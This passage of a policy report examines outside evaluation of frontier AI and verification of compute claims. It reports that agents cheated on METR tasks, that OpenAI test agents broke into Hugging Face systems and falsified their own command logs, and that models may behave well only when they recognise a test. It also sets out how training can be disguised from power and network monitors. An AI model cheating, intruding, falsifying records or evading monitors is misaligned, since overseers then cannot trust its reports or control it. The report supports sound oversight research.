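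The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

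Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

If the invented developer had set its danger threshold at 40 hours, its model would pass under the usual rule and fail under the other two. A developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether its model passed. Choosing the rule before seeing the results would prevent this, though the rule could still be wrong.

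METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR based this judgment partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of its evaluation before publication. The two sides informally understood that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public material. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

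### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

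The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the final visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The additional records led them to expand and revise their account significantly.

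The investigators estimated how much was still missing by taking a random sample of 100 messages and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. An outside team could use the same method whenever a company chooses which files to hand over.

The records showed things that no test of a finished model could have. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal its answers. The investigators could not have learned this by questioning the main model involved, because OpenAI had already blocked access to it.

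There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. OpenAI gave the three people free use of it, worth roughly $400,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate about the same amount for an entire first-level audit, so their figures may be too low for investigations with this much data.

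The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it. Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own commands in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale and in ways that were easy to spot.

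The terms of the visit also did not allow the investigators to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how good its planned remedies were, so their findings are of little use for checking a claim about safeguards. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the public version of the investigators' account to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version quoted more than 100. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

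### When a model recognises the test

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. This weakens the evidence from evaluations, because a model that can distinguish a test from real work may behave differently in each. It might follow the rules only when it expects somebody to check, or hide an ability that would delay its release.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Then:

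misbehaviour seen in tests = true rate × share of tests that the model does not recognise = 1% × 10% = 0.1%

Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of real uses but only 0.1% of tests, because it often recognises a test and then behaves well. Evaluators who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see one bad case instead of ten. Running 100,000 tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low. They could correct it if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but the model may do so without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

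METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that no test before release can distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Records of real work inside the company are especially useful because they do not come from a test. The Hugging Face transcripts are not quite records of this kind, since the agents were trying to pass an evaluation at the time.

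Test recognition is part of a wider problem with predicting behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from a test about behaviour outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that there are more sources of variation in the results when evaluators test groups of agents working together instead of a single model. The proposals for a fund assume that better methods can reduce these uncertainties, but nobody yet knows by how much.

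### Who requires or promises outside checks

In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The code allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

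American states have also taken up the question. Illinois did so in SB 315, and California did so in two bills introduced in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, who would then have gained some protection in lawsuits, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence.

The only federal commitment is voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This wording could mean several weeks of queries or several years with the company's records. IDAIS goes further, calling on states to require independent audits before release. It suggests that for the most capable models, states could also require independent experts to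 approve the safety case before the developer continues training.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by promising to accept the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

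Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such information when the matter is important enough. The evaluators' access is nearly as broad as at Brundage and colleagues' third level, where auditors could examine any system or decision.

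SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture.

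OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the company's agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect it if they did. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of its models.

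Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, but it can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and they provide much less access than an employee has, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. The criticism seems fair for these first agreements, but OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

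Anthropic and OpenAI both had to negotiate over publication. As late as 5 October they were seeking strict editorial control, according to sources for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

Access to staff is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they thought they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this.

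### Research for a fund and audits for developers

A safety and verification fund could easily spend all its money on routine audits. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $10 million would pay for only 16 to 33 first-level audits, and many of the findings would be out of date after the next model release. Governments could require developers to pay for these audits, as companies already do for financial audits, though someone other than the developer might still need to choose the auditor.

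A fund would achieve more by improving the methods that every auditor uses. The two METR investigations and the uncertainty about deployed models suggest several research problems:

- Scoring models that cheat. Researchers could design long tasks with fewer loopholes and compare scoring rules on models whose abilities they already know from other evidence.
- Recognising when a model knows that it is in a test. They could measure how much this changes its behaviour, including when its chain of thought doesn't mention the test, and build more realistic tests from records of ordinary work.
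- Showing that a model lacks an ability. One team could hide a skill in a model and see how much effort another team needs to find it. Repeated trials would give evaluators some basis for deciding when to stop looking.
- Predicting behaviour after release. Researchers could compare test results with later incidents across many models to learn which tests have any predictive value.
- Matching the tested model to the deployed one. This would suit the prize competitions that the Institute for Progress recommends, because judges can readily decide whether a contestant has passed off one model as another.
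- Testing in secret on both sides. Someone needs to show that secure environments work with the largest commercial models, and to pay experts to try to steal the weights or the questions.
- Keeping reliable records. Engineers could develop logs that AI agents cannot alter, and statisticians could improve the methods for estimating what a company has left out.
- Using AI to read the records. Investigators need to know how often AI analysts make mistakes, and whether they are more lenient when they examine copies of themselves.

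## Checking how computing power is used

The invented developer claimed that it trained its model on 20,000 chips for 60 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The evidence to check this has to come from the data centre's electricity supply, network cables, chips and records, and from a separate search for undeclared chips. Testing the model would not settle the claim, because its answers do not show how much computation went into training it. States would have to make the same checks on a larger scale if they agreed to limit training runs.

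### The Oxford Martin design

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a detailed design in 2025, in a long report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*. It involves an operator, the company or state that runs the data centre, and an inspector, who wants to know whether the operator's work followed a rule. The inspector has to find this out without seeing the work itself. The design has three steps:

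1. While the operator's chips run, equipment in the data centre produces "cryptographic commitments" to the code and data they use. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file would give a different string, but nobody can work out the file from the string. The inspector receives only the strings.
2. Later, the inspector chooses some of the strings and asks for the files behind them. The operator sends these to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
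3. Computers in the neutral data centre recalculate the strings to confirm that the files are the originals, then check whether the work followed the rule. Only the result leaves the building.

The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new equipment attached to the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, because an operator would then have to defeat two unrelated systems. Both sides would also have to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously. The report concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but five years of serious effort would make it possible. It offered much less hope of verifying how AI is used in weapons and other mobile devices.

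Several methods could supply the evidence or check it:

| Method | What it could show about the 20,000 chips | What it takes for granted | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Whether they seem to be doing the declared kind of work | The operator cannot tamper with the meter | Experiments on single chips; simulations of data centres |
| Network taps | Which data entered and left the site | There is no other way in or out | Designs and an early pilot |
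| Chip attestation | Which software each chip ran | The chip's owner cannot extract its secret key | On sale, but not designed to resist states |
| Re-running a sample | Whether declared jobs match their descriptions | The list of jobs is complete | Good results for finished models; early results for training |
| AI inspector | A yes or no about secret files | Both sides trust the inspecting model | An idea, with related trials of ordinary code |
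| Intelligence | Whether there are other chips elsewhere | Hidden sites leave traces | Long used for other purposes |

### Reading the electricity supply

A chip's electricity use changes with the work it does, and an inspector can measure the current with a sensor clamped around the supply cable. The operator controls the chip's software and could falsify the chip's own readings, but does not control the inspector's sensor.

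Training leaves a recognisable pattern in the current a chip draws. In each step the chip runs the model on some data, calculates how the weights should change and then updates them. A chip that only answers customers' questions skips the last two stages. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

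The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent. An extra rule raised that figure to at least 98 per cent, though the researchers designed the rule with this disguise in mind. Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.

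An inspector cannot collect examples in advance of every way to disguise forbidden work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

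The false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it looks because the chip was idle for most of those hours and spent less than half an hour answering questions. One alarm is also too few to establish a rate, but if each of the invented developer's 20,000 chips raised false alarms as often, inspectors would receive more than 2,000 an hour. The model in the experiment was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

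The monitor also depends on good recordings of permitted work, just as some methods of checking nuclear warheads depend on an authentic reference warhead. When Kimpson left a permitted task out of the recordings, the monitor sounded almost constantly while the chip did that task, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But when forbidden work contaminated the recordings, the monitor could fail to sound during hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag.

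A single meter for the whole building would be simpler than thousands of sensors. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that detects this rhythm. From five minutes of readings, the simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a meter that checked every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day.

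The most effective disguise hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Small training experiments suggested that an operator using this disguise would need roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good AI model. The figures are promising, but they come from a model of a data centre, and a real one may contain other machines with a similar rhythm.

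Measuring the quantity of work is harder than recognising its type. The meter gives only a total:

energy used = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

The inspector knows the energy used and the declared operations, while the operator influences everything else. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, varied about 25-fold, mainly with the calculation's numerical precision. In the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because a chip performs more operations per second at lower precision.

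The invented developer's 20,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 60 days at full speed. If the A100 result applied to them, about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could be hidden from the meter, three times the declared run. The researchers reduced the worst case to 0.059 of capacity by assuming, among other things, that the inspector can re-run the declared work under the same conditions. About 6 × 10²⁴ operations could then be hidden, or 15 per cent of the declared run. A power meter is therefore a poor check on the compute claim unless inspectors combine it with other methods.

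### Recording what crosses the network

A secretly trained model is of limited use if neither it nor its answers can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device calculates commitments to all the traffic and sends them to the inspector. The operator stores the traffic and must produce any part of it on request.

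Each side might suspect that the device serves the other's interests, so the designers split the light in the optical fibres to give both sides a copy of what the device sends. The operator can confirm that only commitments reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered them, without either having to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Some information could still leak out, mainly through small variations in a model's legitimate answers. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors could prevent most of this leakage if they could reproduce every answer exactly. The design also assumes that the operator has no hidden cable or transmitter, so it needs physical inspections.

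So far, the group has tested the device only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, but engineers have built similar filtering equipment that works at that speed. Amodo, the verification company run by Tom Milton, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

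### Chips that vouch for their own work

Some chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has a valid signature. It can then produce a report, which a secure part of the computer's main processor verifies.

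Chips could attest to much more than this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that would show which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses the possibility of a chip certifying how many arithmetic operations it performed over a period. An inspector could then add up 20,000 signed totals and compare the result with the declared 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

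Attestation avoids the statistical errors of a power meter because a signature is either valid or invalid. But someone could extract a key and use it to sign false statements. In a verification scheme, the chip's owner is the party under suspicion and can work on the chip in private for months, so O'Gara and colleagues consider research into tamper-proofing essential. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to audit training, describes attestation as an "important but incomplete trust boundary" and cites recent attacks on AI workloads in supposedly secure hardware.

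*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer. China, for example, might fear that an American chip contained a hidden spying function. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. This makes it hard to persuade governments to accept new features on AI chips, even if the features work perfectly.

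### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can check a job that the operator has declared by running it again on trusted machines and comparing the results. Computers round numbers, which complicates the comparison because the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with its random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers.

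Their own method has the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers when the model chooses its words. More than 98 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) then match exactly. After 300 tokens, the inspector could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a cheaper, less precise version. The method adds no work for the operator. Very small changes were harder to detect when the inspector and the operator used different chips.

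An inspector may also be able to reproduce a model's answers down to the last digit. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), this is possible if the operator avoids one class of calculation and records details such as the type of chip and the exact weights. Checking a random sample would take only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the operator's business. By comparison, methods that mathematically prove a computation was correct without revealing its contents are still extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer.

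The compute claim is about training, which is harder to repeat because thousands of chips work together. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that anyone can replay a single step on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same result. Many auditors could then check different steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays. They report minimal extra work in tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far below frontier scale.

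Sampling makes all these methods affordable. Suppose that a share f of the declared jobs breaks the rule, that a re-run recognises a violation with probability d, and that the inspector draws n jobs at random. Each draw finds a violation with probability f × d, so:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of jobs break the rule and a re-run always reveals a violation, an inspector who re-runs 299 randomly chosen jobs has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. If a re-run reveals only half the violations, the inspector needs 598 jobs. Cankaya and colleagues use the same calculation for network records. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the false reporting. The total number of jobs has little effect on the sample size needed, as long as the total is much larger than the sample.

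The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The operator commits to the list before the draw and cannot predict or influence which jobs the inspector picks.
- Every job on the list has the same chance of selection.
- The inspector knows d for the disguise that the operator actually uses. If re-runs never recognise that disguise, d is zero and no sample is large enough.
- Honest jobs always pass. If one honest job in 1,000 failed by chance, 299 re-runs would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

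The chance of finding forbidden training also depends on what counts as a job. If a list of a million jobs contained one forbidden training run, inspectors who sampled 299 jobs would almost certainly miss it, however large the run was. They could avoid this by dividing the work into equal pieces, such as chip-hours. The invented developer's run took 28.8 million chip-hours. If forbidden training took up 1 per cent of those hours, inspectors would probably find it by checking a random sample of 299, provided that they could re-run each piece separately.

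The calculation doesn't cover jobs left off the list. If a developer declares 10,000 permitted jobs and secretly runs 5,000 forbidden ones, f is zero for the list, so the chance of detection is also zero, even if the inspector re-runs all 10,000 jobs. The same is true of jobs run at a second data centre that the developer never mentions.

Inspectors can look for unreported work at a declared site by "compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The inspectors add up the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. If the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator probably did not carry one out. However, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. Honest operators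 would have to declare these repetitions, or the gap could look suspicious.

### An inspector that answers only yes or no

Ordinary code can check whether the total computing power recorded in a set of logs is below a limit. Other questions need judgment, such as whether a program described as a weather simulation is really training an AI model. An AI inspector could read the secret files inside a neutral data centre and return only "yes" or "no". Both sides would then erase the inspector and everything it had read.

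A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions, and on how many to allow, before the inspection begins.

They would also have to trust the AI inspector, although nobody can check a large model line by line like ordinary code. The operator might worry that the other side had trained the model to leak secrets through its answers, while the other side might worry that the operator had written its files to mislead the model. Mistakes are likely even without deception, as Wijk and colleagues found with their AI analysts at OpenAI.

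OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the closest practical trial. According to Harack, the participants inspected the checking code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Because people could examine the code, the trial provides little evidence about an AI inspector. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automated checks would be enough for an agreement or whether people would have to settle ambiguous cases. They also call for research into how to show that a secret test does what its owner claims.

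### Finding undeclared data centres

States would need satellite images, intelligence work and records of large investments in chips and power to find a second data centre that the developer had kept secret. Harack and colleagues consider these methods essential because they can reveal the broad shape of another state's AI activities and make false declarations riskier, but limited because they cannot show in any detail what the chips are computing.

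High electricity use is one clue. At the 1.1 kilowatts per chip that Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume in their simulation, a second site with 20,000 chips would use up to 22 megawatts. Other kinds of industrial site use as much, so an analyst would need further evidence, such as cooling equipment, network cables or deliveries.

The chips themselves may be easier to track. If sales records showed that a country had acquired 100,000 AI chips and its declared sites held 80,000, inspectors would know that 20,000 were missing, enough for a run like the invented developer's. This works only if the records are good and begin early enough, which is why Harack and colleagues want states to start tracking chips and chip-making equipment now. Some gaming graphics cards complicate the count because they are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

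Employees may know about a hidden site even when satellites miss it. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are quick to set up, but Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable to be an agreement's only means of verification. Baker and colleagues discuss a technical alternative, tamper-proof chips that block forbidden computations. This would work even at undeclared sites, but only on chips made with the feature.

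### Secrecy, and why skilled attackers must test the methods

More detailed measurements let inspectors verify more, but also make it easier for them to steal secrets. A fast sensor on a chip's power cable may reveal hidden training, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. A slow meter on the whole building exposes less but also provides weaker evidence. The neutral data centre is meant to ease this conflict, but it would hold secrets from both sides and be an obvious target for spies.

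A state may refuse inspections of a data centre on a military base for reasons unrelated to AI. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, which would make later inspections easier to accept.

Before relying on any of these methods, states need skilled testers to try to defeat them. Researchers often report high accuracy against the disguises they thought of, but accuracy can fall sharply when somebody tries harder to evade detection. Rahman and Tajdari, whose work Gargiulo and Kulp cite, detected 98 per cent of training from the chips' own readings, but only 43 per cent when the most difficult disguise was used. In Kimpson's experiment, nobody adapted the disguises to the monitor, whereas a government that wanted to cheat could study the monitor for years. Silent failures make this more serious, because months without an alarm might mean either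 that the operator is honest or that the monitor no longer works.

The testers need to know about chips, power systems and networks as well as AI, and they need permission to publish negative results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, already runs a testbed with racks of H100 chips, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods. According to Amodo's post, the team controls the test plan and publishes its negative results. The post is the builders' own account, and they stand to gain from wider use of the technology, so the team's published findings will be better evidence than the post.

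### The sceptics' case and the replies

Training methods may change faster than the tools for detecting them. The building-wide power meter detects training from chips working in step, and its designers did not test it on training without this pattern. Developers may also learn to spread a run across many small sites. The best reply is to check whether chips are doing their declared work, as Kimpson's monitor does, instead of looking for signs of training. Harack and colleagues also designed their scheme on the assumption that spreading out a training run will reduce its efficiency only slightly. Their scheme therefore has to extend inspections to small data centres, which makes verification possible in principle but more expensive and intrusive.

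A second worry is that better algorithms will make limits on computing power obsolete. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result, the invented developer would need 2,500 chips after three years instead of 20,000. Harack and colleagues also assume rapid progress, but they reply that AI will always need hardware, so inspectors can use the hardware to check other rules, such as which data went into a model or whether it passed a safety test. This answers the objection to verification in general, but not the objection to a fixed limit on operations. Governments would have to keep lowering such a limit, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

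Hidden sites are the most serious objection to the compute claim, because even perfectly accurate checks at declared sites would not find them. Supporters can reply that a cheating state would have to hide chips, electricity use, construction and staff for as long as the agreement lasts. This is a good argument when a secret site would need hundreds of thousands of chips, but a much weaker one when it would need only a few thousand, especially if the state bought them before anyone began counting. A small hidden site might ruin a ban on a dangerous type of model but make little difference to a limit on the largest training runs.

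Finally, the equipment may arrive too late. Harack and colleagues expect that new features on AI chips would take several years to design, produce and spread through the world's data centres. They think engineers could design, build and install equipment outside the chips much sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. However, they say the cost and difficulty of using network equipment on a large scale are still unknown, and they estimate that a robust overall system would take a few years. Several months seems plausible for a first working system at a cooperative site. States that wanted to rely on it to check one another would also need time to inspect the hardware, build the neutral data centre and repair whatever the attackers broke.

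## What is spent now and what the proposed targets would mean

Governments, philanthropies and companies commit hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety research outside the frontier developers. Very little of this money goes to verification. The sums are hard to add up because funders announce them for different periods and often include the value of computing time.

### The Alignment Project

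The UK-led Alignment Project is the existing programme most like the Venice funds, although it doesn't cover verification. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 a second group of backers added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the total. The institute does not say how much each of the other backers gave.

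Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute can also offer cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and regular advice from its own alignment researchers. Private backers may invest in projects that could become businesses.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants, fewer than one in 13 of those that applied. If they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international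 coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The projects vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, but the institute does not list that board among the bodies that assessed proposals.

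Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026. The grantees have had less than a year to work, so it is too early to judge the programme by its research.

The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, however, it said on its website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. In June, several members of the institute's alignment team, which ran the project, had left to found a research nonprofit called Resolution with the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Their departure may have made a second round harder to organise, but neither organisation linked the two in its announcement.

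At least some of the Alignment Project's £27 million also seems to come from national budgets that pay for each country's own researchers, rather than from a single pool. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that the Canadian government's research programme funded two of its researchers' projects as part of the project.

### Other public programmes

The British government spends more on the AI Security Institute itself than on the outside researchers the institute supports. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Much of this money will probably pay for the institute's own staff and computing.

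The £120 million is part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, lists the rest: £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, and £60 million for a national "cyber shield". None of these is a fund for verification research.

The institute has also run smaller grant schemes. The first supports 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from the University of Cambridge centre C2D3, lists each seed grant at £200,000 for 12 months, so the 20 grants would total about £4 million.

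The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has two relevant programmes. Safeguarded AI, launched with a budget of £59 million, pays teams to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes experts in formal verification, which is different from checking developers' claims, so this money should not count as verification spending. Scaling Trust concerns how AI agents could deal with one another securely. Both programmes were accepting applications in September 2026.

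Canada's 2024 federal budget allocated C$50 million over five years to a national AI safety institute. The research organisation CIFAR runs the institute's independent research programme. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help for its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. That money buys tests and advice the office needs, so it is closer to a contract than to a research fund.

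The largest relevant sum in the United States is still only a proposed budget for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed $84 million a year, based on an assumed staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended between $50 million and $100 million. Either budget would mostly pay for expertise within government, though the Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to organise a group of outside evaluators.

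### Philanthropies and companies

The largest grant by far went to the former British officials. Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution $160 million in July 2026. Its chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026)). Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The two sides confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

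This one grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving also decided on it much faster, since it did not have to compare 800 applications or agree on them with other donors. But the grant supports one organisation, which for now has no other funder. Few other groups will benefit, though Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the money to other researchers.

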